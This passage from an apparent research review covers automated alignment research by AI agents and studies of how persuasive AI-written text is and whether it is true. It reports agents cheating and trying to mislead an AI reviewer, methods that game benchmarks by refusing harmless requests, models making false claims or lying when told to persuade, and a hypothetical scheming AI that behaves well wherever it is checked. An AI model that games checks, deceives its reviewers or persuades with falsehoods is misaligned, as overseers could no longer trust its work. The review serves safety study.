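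They also used AI monitors to check the agents' work. One read each method's code and blocked methods that used benchmark data or copied from a stronger model. Another compared the code with the agent's mini-paper and rejected the method if the two differed materially or if the paper left out something a reader would need to repeat the work. Agents therefore had some reason to describe their methods accurately, but nobody tested whether the papers correctly explained why the methods should work.

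On all ten faults, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Chen and colleagues then picked a leading method for each fault and tried it on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the gains held up. They also ran Petri, a tool in which one AI invents situations that might bring out the fault and another rates the model's behaviour. The chosen methods beat the untrained model in almost every comparison.

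Chen and colleagues' results on cheating are useful evidence that test scores are hard to influence by persuasion. Of the 39 methods they confirmed as cheating, eight involved an attempt to mislead the automated reviewer about a forbidden plan, and none of those eight reached the top three on its leaderboard. The only one of the 39 that did was a lucky second run of a method that already worked. These figures cover only the cheating the researchers caught, and they note that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

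For comparison with the agents, 28 researchers contributed 30 ideas. They averaged two and a half years in AI safety, and each had published on at least one of the faults. They had up to eight hours per idea and could use AI to search for papers and help with writing, but the idea had to be their own. The agents won on all seven faults, but this is less impressive than it sounds, even apart from the people getting only one attempt. On three faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check that the model had kept its general abilities. On the other four, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours to overtake the best human idea.

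Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method were similar, since both trained the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as it gives without pressure.

The study covers only faults that people already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have no target to work toward when a fault is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Testing for faults that appear only after days of independent work would take much longer than the study's 30-minute experiments. The researchers also did not check whether the improvements last when a model is trained extensively on other tasks afterward.

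### Someone still has to judge the benchmark

Bowkis and colleagues would say that tests like these move the difficult judgement to interpreting the scores. In their picture of early automation, agents work to improve scores while people judge whether a result will hold outside the experiment, whether a model has improved or has only learned to do well on the measure, and whether the tests cover enough situations. Bowkis and colleagues expect people to make systematic errors in these judgements.

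The study contains examples of scores that would have been misleading on their own. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the blog version of the study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe a team of agents that worked on prompt injection with only one benchmark to improve. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same fault, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, so the model got worse on the second.

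The result was similar for jailbreaks. Three teams each worked on a different benchmark, and on average, each team's winning method barely changed the three measures that team had not worked on. On two of the benchmarks, agents could also score very well by making the model refuse more requests of every kind. Some of these models answered as few as 6% of harmless requests, while Chen and colleagues required at least 58%.

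Past some point, a higher score across several benchmarks stopped being informative. Chen and colleagues ran Petri on methods from different places on the deception leaderboard, with 10 as the worst possible rating. The untrained model scored 7.5, a method near the bottom 8.1, one near the middle 5.4 and the winner 5.7, so moving from the middle to the top of the leaderboard brought no detectable improvement. Because they tested only four methods per fault, they treat this as a question for further work.

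The methods passed the check on general abilities even though the model got worse at following precise instructions in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. They passed because the check could only detect drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. The blog version includes the claim that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". In the paper, Chen and colleagues drop the word "objective" and contrast benchmarks chosen in advance with open-ended human judgement.

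That more careful wording is defensible, and it is the best answer to Bowkis and colleagues. People chose the benchmarks before any agent had written anything, so the agents that stood to gain had no part in the choice and could not talk them into a different test afterwards. They read about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each benchmark before accepting it. They had to judge only a few dozen benchmarks instead of 1,601 mini-papers. They could also check some of their judgements with more tests, which is how they learned that improving the score on a single benchmark doesn't carry over.

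So the reply does not show that tests leave people as exposed to persuasion as reading does. Judging a narrow claim, such as that a method makes a small model less likely to give in to a user's false belief, depends mostly on fixed tests and little on how persuasive the write-up is.

The reply succeeds against wider claims. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the model scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. No benchmark can show a developer whether a model that scores 65% is nearly as safe as one that scores 72%, or whether either is safe. Chen and colleagues say the result does not directly apply to overall alignment.

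Adding tests would narrow this gap but not close it, because every test is a stand-in for how a powerful AI would behave where it could do serious harm. Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents to begin designing the measures. A flaw in such a measure would affect all the research that relied on it, and the people approving the measure would be reading an AI's explanation of why it was good.

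## What makes AI text persuasive, and what a good explanation shares with it

When people approve a measure after reading an AI's explanation, they depend on the explanation to show them the measure's flaws as well as its merits. This works only if what convinces them is related to the measure's quality. Most of what researchers know about convincing AI-written text comes from experiments on political opinions, which test persuasiveness but rarely clarity.

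### Facts and evidence persuade best

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 adults in the UK talked by text with one of 19 language models. The models ranged from open ones that run on a laptop to some of the most advanced at the time, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. In each conversation, the model argued for one position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

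The researchers assigned each model one of eight instructions at random. One was only to be as persuasive as possible. Six others were to present a lot of facts and evidence, to draw out the person's views before arguing, to tell stories, to show that similar people agreed, to appeal to the person's moral values, or to borrow the rhetoric of parliamentary debates. The eighth described all of these strategies and let the model choose.

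The instruction to use facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to persuade, an improvement of 27%. The next best instruction gained 1.4 points over the bare one. Instructions to appeal to moral values or to draw out the person's views first did worse than the bare one. Giving the model information about the person, such as their age and politics, added less than half a point on average.

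The most persuasive strategy was also the closest to what a good research assistant does, as you would expect if explaining and persuading were one skill. This might be reassuring, but only if the evidence is true, since people who change their minds because of true evidence are doing what they should.

Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o pick out every fact-checkable claim in the conversations, 466,769 in all. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim's accuracy. On a sample of 198 messages, the AI's counts and ratings agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers (correlations of 0.87 and 0.84). The ratings put 81% of the claims as more accurate than not, but with the most persuasive models, the most persuasive instruction lowered that share considerably.

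| Model | Accurate claims, facts-and-evidence instruction | Accurate claims, other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when instructed to use facts and evidence, and fewer than 10 under the other instructions. At these rates, a participant would see nine or more false claims in one conversation, compared with about two under the other instructions.

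Something similar happened when the researchers selected for persuasiveness directly. They trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds, then had a chatbot write at least 12 candidate replies at each turn and send the one with the highest predicted effect. On open models this raised persuasiveness by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points, although nobody had asked for false claims. A second method, training models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations, raised accuracy by 4.9 points and left persuasiveness almost unchanged.

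The false claims may have been a by-product of the persuasion, with no effect of their own. When the researchers told one large model to make up information, it became no more persuasive, though this is a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the conditions, the number of inaccurate claims also did not predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. A model pushed to produce more facts than it reliably knows may get more of them wrong.

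### When the AI has to write at human speed

Claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims an AI or a person makes in one conversation, predicted persuasion well in the 2025 experiments. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change. Hackenburg and colleagues suggested that AI might be more persuasive than even expert humans because it can produce many claims quickly.

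Earlier comparisons had not shown a clear lead for AI or for people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled studies that compared messages from the two, and found an average difference in persuasiveness close to zero (0.02 standard deviations in the AI's favour). The results varied a lot between studies, so the average may hide cases in which one was clearly better.

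Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, chose much stronger human opponents. They ran four preregistered experiments, recording their plans before collecting data, with 18,978 conversations. The opponents included 56 elite debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semifinals of a big international tournament. Four were world champions. The debaters chose the policy issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more.

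Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions, where they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only about a point, which could have been chance, and the AI was still 4.1 points more persuasive.

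Without limits, the AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, give or take about 1.7), and its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Participants' ratings of the strength of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Their ratings of how well the AI understood them and how enjoyable the conversation was fell by a little over half as much.

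The AI influenced what people did with small sums of money as well as the opinions they stated. In the fourth experiment, it competed with 18 professional canvassers from a fundraising firm to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to a children's charity. Using concrete facts about what a donation achieves, the AI raised giving by 21 pence over the control group, compared with about 7 pence for the canvassers.

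The effects on opinion also faded. At a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. The fading would matter less to a research team, which might decide whether to build on a proposal within a week of reading it.

### Why claim density may not be the cause

Across 13 groups of AI and human persuaders, average claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. A correlation this strong can arise even if the claims don't cause the persuasion.

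Suppose a company gives some of its sales staff, chosen at random, twice as long with each customer, and they mention more facts about the product and sell more of it. The extra facts may have increased sales, or the staff may have used the time to answer customers' doubts. Because the company changed only the time, its records would show a strong correlation between facts and sales either way.

Slowing the AI down also changed more than the number of claims. It cut the number of words by four-fifths and added a wait before each message, so the AI had less room for everything, including claims, examples and answers to objections. In the 2025 experiments, the researchers assigned the instructions at random, so the instructions did cause the differences in persuasion. But telling a model to use facts and evidence may also change how it organises an argument or which points it picks. Neither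 study varied the number of claims while keeping length and speed the same.

There is some evidence that the number of claims matters apart from the number of words. When Hackenburg and colleagues put both into one statistical model, claims had the stronger association with persuasion. But the coached debaters, who made 54% more claims, added only 1.6 per conversation, for a total of roughly four or five. The slowed AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive, which suggests that the number of claims isn't all that matters.

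A more direct test is *Just the Facts* (2026), in which an AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy beliefs and different groups got altered versions of it. The version that had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument reduced belief by only 3.8 points, about 7 points less than the standard version. None of the other changes made a credible difference. This is good causal evidence that evidence and argument persuade people. It doesn't show that 37 claims persuade better than 12, because that version left out all of the evidence, and the reasoning as well.

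Hackenburg and colleagues say that their data cannot settle why making more claims should make a text more persuasive. They offer three possibilities. Each claim may persuade readers a little, in which case false claims do too. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular reader finds convincing, and then a few false claims might hardly matter. Or readers may treat the length of the list as a sign of a strong case, without weighing its contents. The last possibility would be the worst for a review team, because thirty weak reasons would persuade it as much as one good one.

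The AI's effect faded less than the human persuaders' effect, keeping about 14% of its original size compared with 5%. Opinions formed with little thought tend to be less stable, so we might expect the AI's effect to fade faster if people had accepted its arguments without thinking much about them. This counts a little against the idea that participants were merely impressed by volume, but the remaining effects are too small to support a stronger conclusion.

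Participants were poor at noticing which claims were wrong. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was barely correlated (0.05) with whether the participant felt that the partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with feeling that one had learned a lot as accurate claims were. Conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, so a participant talking to the unrestricted AI encountered a new claim about every 23 seconds.

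### Persuasive explanations of an AI's predictions

Political conversations have no right answers, so the experiments above can't show whether persuasive text makes people's decisions better or worse. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) studied decisions that do. Its 320 participants predicted either whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than $108,000 a year. For each of 20 cases, they saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. One group saw no explanation of the prediction. Three others saw one that the researchers had asked the model to write plainly, persuasively, or in a style of propaganda and logical fallacies.

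The explanations did not measurably change the accuracy of people's decisions, but they led people to follow the AI more often, and the increase was clearest for the plain explanations. A follow-up analysis suggested that accuracy stayed the same because people followed wrong predictions more often as well as right ones. In some conditions, the increase was larger for the wrong ones.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Of 100 predictions, 70 are right and 30 are wrong. Without explanations, people follow 56 of the right predictions and reject 12 of the wrong ones, so they decide correctly in 68 cases. With explanations, they follow 59 of the right predictions and reject 9 of the wrong ones, which is again 68 correct decisions. Their accuracy hasn't changed, but they now follow 21 of the wrong predictions instead of 18, so their false acceptance rate has risen from 60% to 70%.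 That increase would be serious if they were judging alignment proposals, and a team that recorded only accuracy would miss it.

The explanations gave readers little help in catching mistakes. In one case, a student had never failed a class, had two absences and studied five to ten hours a week. The plain explanation listed these facts as good signs. The propaganda version called the student "destined to pass" and described any other view as "a baseless attack". Participants could already see the same facts in the table, and neither explanation added information they lacked, such as how often students with this record fail.

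Marusich and colleagues acknowledge that they could not change persuasiveness alone. Their three kinds of explanation were similar in length and reading difficulty, and automated tools for detecting persuasive writing confirmed that the styles differed. But the propaganda version also contained exaggerated and manipulative language. People followed the AI less often with it than with the plain version and took longer to decide, perhaps because they found it unconvincing. So the text the software rated most persuasive may not have persuaded readers most, and the experiment can't show the effect of making an explanation more convincing without changing anything else.

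### Changing the wording and keeping the meaning

Singh, Singla and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the effect of wording from the effect of content. They collected 180 million tweets from company accounts and found about 1.57 million pairs in which the same account had posted nearly the same message within 45 days and one version had received many more likes. They used these pairs to build PersuasionBench, a set of tests that includes giving a model the less popular tweet and asking for a better version.

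The researchers then trained a model with 13 billion parameters, small by the standards of the time, on this material. For the rewriting tests, they used a second model, trained to predict likes, to compare the versions. It predicted that the small model's rewrites would beat GPT-4o's about 58% of the time. The second model picked the more popular of two real tweets about 81% of the time, so its predictions are a rough guide.

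Likes are also a poor measure of persuasion. People like a tweet because it is funny or because they already agree with it, and nobody measured whether the tweets changed any beliefs. Some of the tests let the model add a picture or stress a different selling point, which changes more than the wording. The work does suggest that two messages with much the same content can get quite different reactions, and that a model can learn to write the version that people react to.

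Singh and colleagues recount a 1978 experiment in which the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues had someone ask to use a photocopier ahead of other people. When the person gave no reason, 60% agreed. When the person added "because I am in a rush", 94% agreed. When the person instead said "because I need to make copies", which is true of everyone who wants a photocopier, 93% agreed. For a small favour, a sentence with the form of a reason but no content was enough. People presumably examine reasons more carefully when more is at stake, but a reviewer on page nine of a ten-page plan may not check every one.

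### Persuasion that nobody asked for

In most of these experiments the researchers told the AI to persuade, whereas a team would ask a research assistant to explain. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, studied what chatbots do when nobody asks them to persuade. They simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, starting from questions posted on Reddit about marketing, politics, mental health and how things work. They told the model to be persuasive in some conversations and gave it only minimal instructions in others. Another AI labelled which of 40 persuasive techniques each reply used.

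Of the models' 7,657 replies, 7,654 contained at least one technique, compared with 63% of 372 popular human answers to the same questions. The table gives approximate shares for three of the techniques.

| Technique in the reply | AI, ordinary answer | AI told to persuade | Human answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasons | 69% | 77% | 23% |
| Framing (stressing some aspects over others) | 34% | 53% | 5% |
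| Inviting the person to reflect | 21% | 4% | 3% |

The nearly perfect score is less alarming than it sounds, because the list of techniques includes giving logical reasons. By that measure, any mathematical proof counts as persuasion, and so does almost any good explanation. Poungpeth and colleagues also caution that a technique's presence doesn't show that the message persuades anyone, and the people in these conversations were simulated.

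The change between the first two columns is more informative. When told to persuade, the models gave logical reasons slightly more often, but they used much more framing and almost stopped inviting the person to reflect. So an AI that is explaining and one that is trying to win agreement give reasons about equally often. They differ more in whether they present the other side and leave the reader room to disagree, and a reader who sees only one version of a proposal may not notice that either is missing.

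### What the two have in common

A good explanation of the ten-page plan would contain many specific claims, and so would a persuasive defence of a flawed plan. Critics need specific claims to check, so removing some would give them less to work with, but their time is limited. A reader who can check six claims covers half of a text that makes 12 and about a sixth of a text that makes 37. A text with more claims can therefore give critics more to check and still be checked less thoroughly.

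Fluent writing also helps both to explain and to persuade, though the evidence for its effect is less direct because none of these experiments varied fluency alone. In the study by Marusich and colleagues, plain, smoothly written explanations with no persuasive language made people follow wrong predictions more often.

The evidence on whether confidence makes AI text more persuasive is mixed. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) cites work on AI news chatbots in which people found a chatbot more trustworthy and persuasive when it confidently presented claims backed by evidence. Either the confidence or the evidence could explain that result. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI used fewer emphatic words and hedged less than the human persuaders, and that accounting for these differences did not reduce the AI's persuasive advantage. A confident tone doesn't help a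 reader judge whether a claim is right, since an author can state a sound result and a mistaken one with the same confidence.

Support that the reader can check, such as test results with the code to rerun them, is easier to supply for a sound plan than for a flawed one. In the political experiments, persuasion depended little on such support, at least among people who had no time to check it. Accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about the same amount of opinion change.

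Those experiments did not measure what happens when readers do have the time, or how much less persuasive an AI is when it may make only true claims. They also did not have the same persuader argue for both true and false claims, which is how researchers would measure a truth advantage. But they suggest that developers who reward an AI for winning agreement should not expect it to also give support that readers can check. The AI can win agreement by adding more claims, which usually takes less work than running the tests.

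## Whether AI arguments persuade more when they are true

To test whether AI arguments persuade more when they are true, researchers need questions whose answers they know. They have an AI argue for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others, then count how often people agree with it. An AI is persuasive if people often agree with it in both cases. The gap between its two success rates is its truth advantage, which measures how much its arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

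In a made-up example, people agree with AI A on 90% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones, and with AI B on 60% and 10%. A developer who tested only right answers would choose A. But the gap in agreement between right and wrong answers is 5 percentage points for A and 50 for B. A person's agreement raises the odds that the answer is right by a factor of 6 for B (60/10), but only about 1.06 for A (90/85).

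If explaining and persuading are one skill, true arguments should be only slightly more persuasive than false ones, but there is a long tradition of expecting a large gap. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) traces this hope to John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* and to the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are better at judging whom and what to believe than many suppose. Someone who defends a false answer is more likely to contradict themselves or to need a faulty step, which a listener can notice. If so, people who hear enough argument will tend toward the truth, and persuasive AI will do less damage. Christiano's faith in long evaluations rests on a similar idea.

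### A quiz with paid persuaders

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 888 people take a ten-question online quiz and rewarded correct answers. The questions covered trivia, common illusions and forecasts, and each had two possible answers. Some people took the quiz alone. Others chatted about each question with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. The human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were pushing. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers knew their partner might be a person or an AI, and might not be helpful.

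Claude won agreement for 89% of right answers and 46% of wrong ones, a gap of 43 points. Human persuaders won agreement for 85% and 35%, a gap of 50 points. These gaps overstate how much truth helped the persuaders, because people who took the quiz alone chose the right answer 70% of the time and the wrong one 30% of the time, which is already a gap of 40 points.

A more useful comparison is between the accuracy of quiz takers who had a persuader and that of people who took the quiz alone. The table includes a follow-up study, with its own group of solo quiz takers, that used the Chinese model DeepSeek v3.

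| Persuader | Accuracy alone | Accuracy when it argued for the right answer | Accuracy when it argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% (+12.2) | 55.1% (−15.1) |
| Paid humans | 70.2% | 78.0% (+7.8) | 62.4% (−7.8) |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% (+8.3) | 57.8% (−17.5) |

On this measure, true arguments no longer have an advantage. The humans helped as much as they harmed, and both models harmed more than they helped. Averaged across both directions, people who talked to Claude or to a human did about as well as people who had no help, and people who talked to DeepSeek did nearly 5 points worse.

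However, this comparison is biased against truthful persuasion, because people who took the quiz alone already got 70% of the answers right. Arguments for right answers could correct only the other 30%, while arguments for wrong answers could change the full 70%. Claude corrected about 41% of the answers that would have been wrong and reversed about 22% of those that would have been right, which again looks like an advantage for the truth. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the high baseline may have distorted the comparison. Comparing these percentages also has a problem, because many of the people who answered correctly knew the answer and were therefore harder to persuade.

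Claude was more persuasive than the paid humans whether it argued for right or wrong answers. On the kinds of question that both studies used, DeepSeek beat the humans only when it argued for wrong answers (35% agreement, compared with 28% for the humans). Liu and colleagues did not assign people to the two models at random, so we can't tell from the results which model is more persuasive.

Both models used words such as "completely" and "definitely" more often than the human persuaders. This was the only one of five text features the researchers examined together that helped explain Claude's lead. DeepSeek used such words even more often but was less persuasive overall, so they explain at most a small part of that lead. Still, the finding suggests that a confident tone can help an AI persuade.

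One result offered some support for Mercier's view. Claude's success in arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points with each question, but its success in arguing for right answers did not clearly fall. DeepSeek's results were similar. After quiz takers stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it, their agreement with Claude fell from 73% to 60%. They seem to have learned something about Claude's reliability, though this analysis was exploratory.

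### Advisers with a record

To account for prior knowledge, Jones and colleagues studied conversations in which the participant disagreed with the adviser, and recorded how sure the participant was beforehand. They wrote 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. One asked whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone in a canoe puts a rock from the canoe into the water. (It falls.) In a trial run, people got 47% of the questions right, about the same as guessing.

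Each participant answered all 30 questions, then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each and answered those five again. In three of the four experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that is no longer available. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. In the first four conversations it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth it always argued against the participant's own answer, so it could succeed only by changing their mind.

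The experiments differed in whether participants saw the correct answer after each conversation and in how sure participants were about the last question.

| Adviser and feedback | Confidence before the last conversation | Success if always right before | Success if right half the time | Success if always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: GPT-4.5, feedback | 21% | 95% | 80% | 61% |
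| Experiment 2: GPT-4.5, no feedback | 23% | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: GPT-4.5, feedback | 95% | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Experiment 3: GPT-4.5, no feedback | 95% | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| Experiment 4: GPT-5, feedback | 90% | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| Experiment 4: humans, feedback | 90% | 51% | 45% | not tested |

When participants got feedback, they relied less on an AI that had been wrong. Without feedback, they trusted an AI that had been wrong four times in a row as much as one that had been right four times. The difference between 48% and 38% in the third experiment could easily be due to chance.

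Those two figures are false acceptance rates. The last question in the third experiment was always one that the participant had answered correctly and felt very sure about, so both advisers were arguing for a wrong answer, including the one that had a perfect record until then. Nearly half the people who talked to a consistently wrong AI gave up their correct answer.

Feedback showing that the adviser had been accurate also made people easier to mislead on the one occasion when it was wrong. When participants knew that the adviser had been right four times, it talked 67% of them out of a right answer, compared with 38% of those who had an equally good adviser but no feedback. A scheming AI that behaved well wherever people could check it would benefit from the same effect.

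Participants' trust in the adviser was high from the start, although Jones and colleagues had expected them to be wary at first and to trust it more as it proved accurate. In the first conversation of the fourth experiment, which used paid adults recruited online, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, and human advisers persuaded 50%. Feedback mostly gave people reasons to trust the AI less.

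### How large the truth advantage was

A participant may agree with an adviser because of its record rather than its argument. To separate the two, Jones and colleagues pooled only conversations in which the adviser's record was unrelated to whether it was now right. These were everyone's first conversation, before there was any record, and the last conversations in experiments 1, 2 and 4, where the researchers varied whether the adviser was right. They left out the last conversations of experiment 3 because the adviser was always wrong in them. They also counted only conversations in which the participant initially disagreed with the adviser.

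| Adviser and conversations | Number | Average confidence beforehand | Success arguing for the truth | Success arguing for a falsehood | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, first conversations | 290 | 90% | 82% | 60% | 22 points |
| AI, last conversations | 387 | 47% | 81% | 78% | 3 points |
| AI, both | 677 | 65% | 81% | 71% | 10 points |
| Humans, first conversations | 56 | 86% | 51% | 43% | 8 points |
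| Humans, last conversations | 122 | 89% | 65% | 33% | 32 points |
| Humans, both | 178 | 88% | 59% | 34% | 25 points |

The truth advantage, meaning how much more often advisers succeeded with the truth than with falsehoods, was 10 percentage points for AI and 25 for humans. These figures aren't directly comparable, because all the human advisers took part in experiment 4, where participants were sure of their answers, while many of the AI conversations were about questions that participants were unsure of. In the last conversations of experiment 4, which are more comparable, GPT-5 succeeded 78% of the time with the truth and 63% with falsehoods, a gap of 15 points, compared with 32 for the humans. Even the difference between these two gaps could be due to chance.

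The 10-point gap is little help to someone deciding what to believe. Agreement with the AI raises the odds that its answer is right by a factor of 1.14 (81 over 71), while agreement with a human adviser raises them by a factor of 1.74. If the same factors applied to 100 alignment proposals, 20 of them sound, about 22% of the proposals that reviewers accepted from the AI would be sound, compared with about 30% of those they accepted from humans. These percentages only give a sense of scale, because changing one's mind about a quiz question differs from accepting a proposal.

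### Where the advantage came from

The AI's truth advantage depended mostly on how confident people were. Jones and colleagues estimated that, among people who were 50% confident in their answer, the AI changed the minds of 83% of those who were wrong and 82% of those who were right. Among people who were 90% confident, it changed the minds of 77% of those who were wrong and 60% of those who were right. Most of the advantage therefore came from people who already knew the right answer and kept it, and the argument itself did little to help people who were unsure.

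That weakens the hope that true arguments will prevail on their own, because people usually consult an AI about things they are unsure of. In these experiments, participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their answers, and 45% of those confident answers were wrong.

Conversation did make the adviser more persuasive, especially when its answer was right. In one group of the third experiment, the adviser only stated that a certain answer was correct, without arguing for it. Among people without feedback, it changed 25% of minds with right answers and 32% with wrong ones in the first four rounds. When the AI could argue, it changed 81% with right answers and 48% with wrong ones. Mercier's mechanism seems to need a real exchange with someone who knows enough to push back.

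The same participants had resisted many of the adviser's false claims in the early rounds, but in the last round they trusted it as much as other people trusted an adviser that had always been right. Jones and colleagues suggest that they were sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

Part of the AI's truth advantage arose because GPT-4.5 sometimes abandoned the false answer it was supposed to defend. It did so most often on a question that asked when a jar would be half full if the sourdough starter in it doubled in size every day and filled it on day 10. The correct answer is day 9, but the model had to argue for day 5. Across all the experiments, AI advisers conceded in 8% of conversations when arguing for a falsehood and in one of 1,467 when arguing for the truth. Without the concessions, the 10-point gap falls to 8 points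 and is no longer clearly different from zero. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, although the researchers had removed the sourdough question by then. If newer models follow their instructions more reliably, this part of the advantage may disappear.

Another possibility is that the AI is better at defending what it would have said anyway. In these experiments the true answer was usually the one the model would have given if asked neutrally, so the researchers could not separate the effect of truth from the effect of the model's own view. In that case, an AI with a false view might persuade people best when arguing for it. The human advisers provide some evidence against this, because they argued for true answers about as successfully when they had got the question wrong themselves (57%) as when they had got it right (55%). But they were much worse at defending answers they believed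 to be false, which may be why their truth advantage was larger than the AI's.

The AI's arguments contained clues to whether its answer was true. It made false statements in 94% of conversations when it argued for a falsehood, compared with 7% when it argued for the truth. When arguing for a falsehood, it was also less likely to use mathematics or scientific principles, and more likely to acknowledge the participant's view before contradicting it. A reader who knew the subject could have used the false statements to reject the answer. Flattery was the tactic most closely linked to successful persuasion, and an AI can flatter people whether its answer is right or wrong.

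### Why readers' ratings can't replace the measurement

The evidence suggests that asking readers how clear or reliable they found an explanation, though easier than running a paired test, would often give the wrong result, because ratings don't always match whether people follow the advice. In the first experiment, the always-wrong AI changed the minds of 61% of its group in the last conversation, yet the same group rated it only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability in a survey afterwards. In the second experiment, people without feedback noticed that the always-right adviser had made fewer mistakes, but they followed all three kinds of adviser equally often.

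High ratings can be misleading. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that people rated an AI they had talked with as more informative if it had argued for a conspiracy theory than if it had argued against one. In the political experiments, false claims were as strongly associated as true ones with people feeling they had learned a lot. A developer who used such ratings to measure clarity would be rewarding persuasion.

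People were also poor at working out why an adviser was wrong. In the first experiment, the researchers had instructed the always-wrong AI to argue for wrong answers, but participants thought it about as likely to have made honest mistakes (5.7 out of 7) as to have been told to mislead them (5.9). A team that received a flawed proposal from a scheming AI might likewise mistake the flaw for carelessness and ask for a corrected version.

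### What short quizzes can't tell us

Most participants in the studies by Jones and colleagues were psychology students in their early twenties who took part for course credit, and nobody earned more for correct answers. In the first experiment, conversations averaged about 1.2 minutes, and the AI's messages were limited to 300 characters. People with more at stake might have thought harder. The quiz by Liu and colleagues partly answers this objection, because its participants did earn more for correct answers and Claude still misled them.

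Participants in both studies were also not allowed to look anything up. Someone with a search engine could have settled many of the questions quickly, and a team reviewing a proposal can run experiments. The results are therefore best read as measuring how arguments affect people who cannot check them.

In the first three experiments, participants who said they had studied physics or logic were no better at resisting the adviser on those subjects, but participants who enjoyed thinking hard were better at resisting it. Only 3% of the self-ratings were at the advanced level, so these results are weak evidence about specialists. The advisers also had to defend an assigned answer and, in the last round, always disagreed with the participant, whereas an AI research assistant would normally choose its own position and might be wrong by accident.

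## Training models to be clear without training them to mislead

How an AI research assistant explains its work depends largely on which outputs its developer rewarded in training. Researchers have compared rewarding models for winning people's approval, for giving correct answers, and for giving correct answers that a weaker checker can also follow.

### Rewarding approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran a widely cited experiment on approval, described in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models on two tasks with known right answers. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a programming puzzle, and about 34 tests determined whether it was right.

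For the story questions, the researchers tried two reward models, which predict people's ratings. One was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about similar stories, the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the replies of two chatbots. They didn't have enough human ratings of programs, so they rewarded the model for programs that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated people in a trial run, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. This reward agreed with people's verdicts almost as well as people agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63, respectively).

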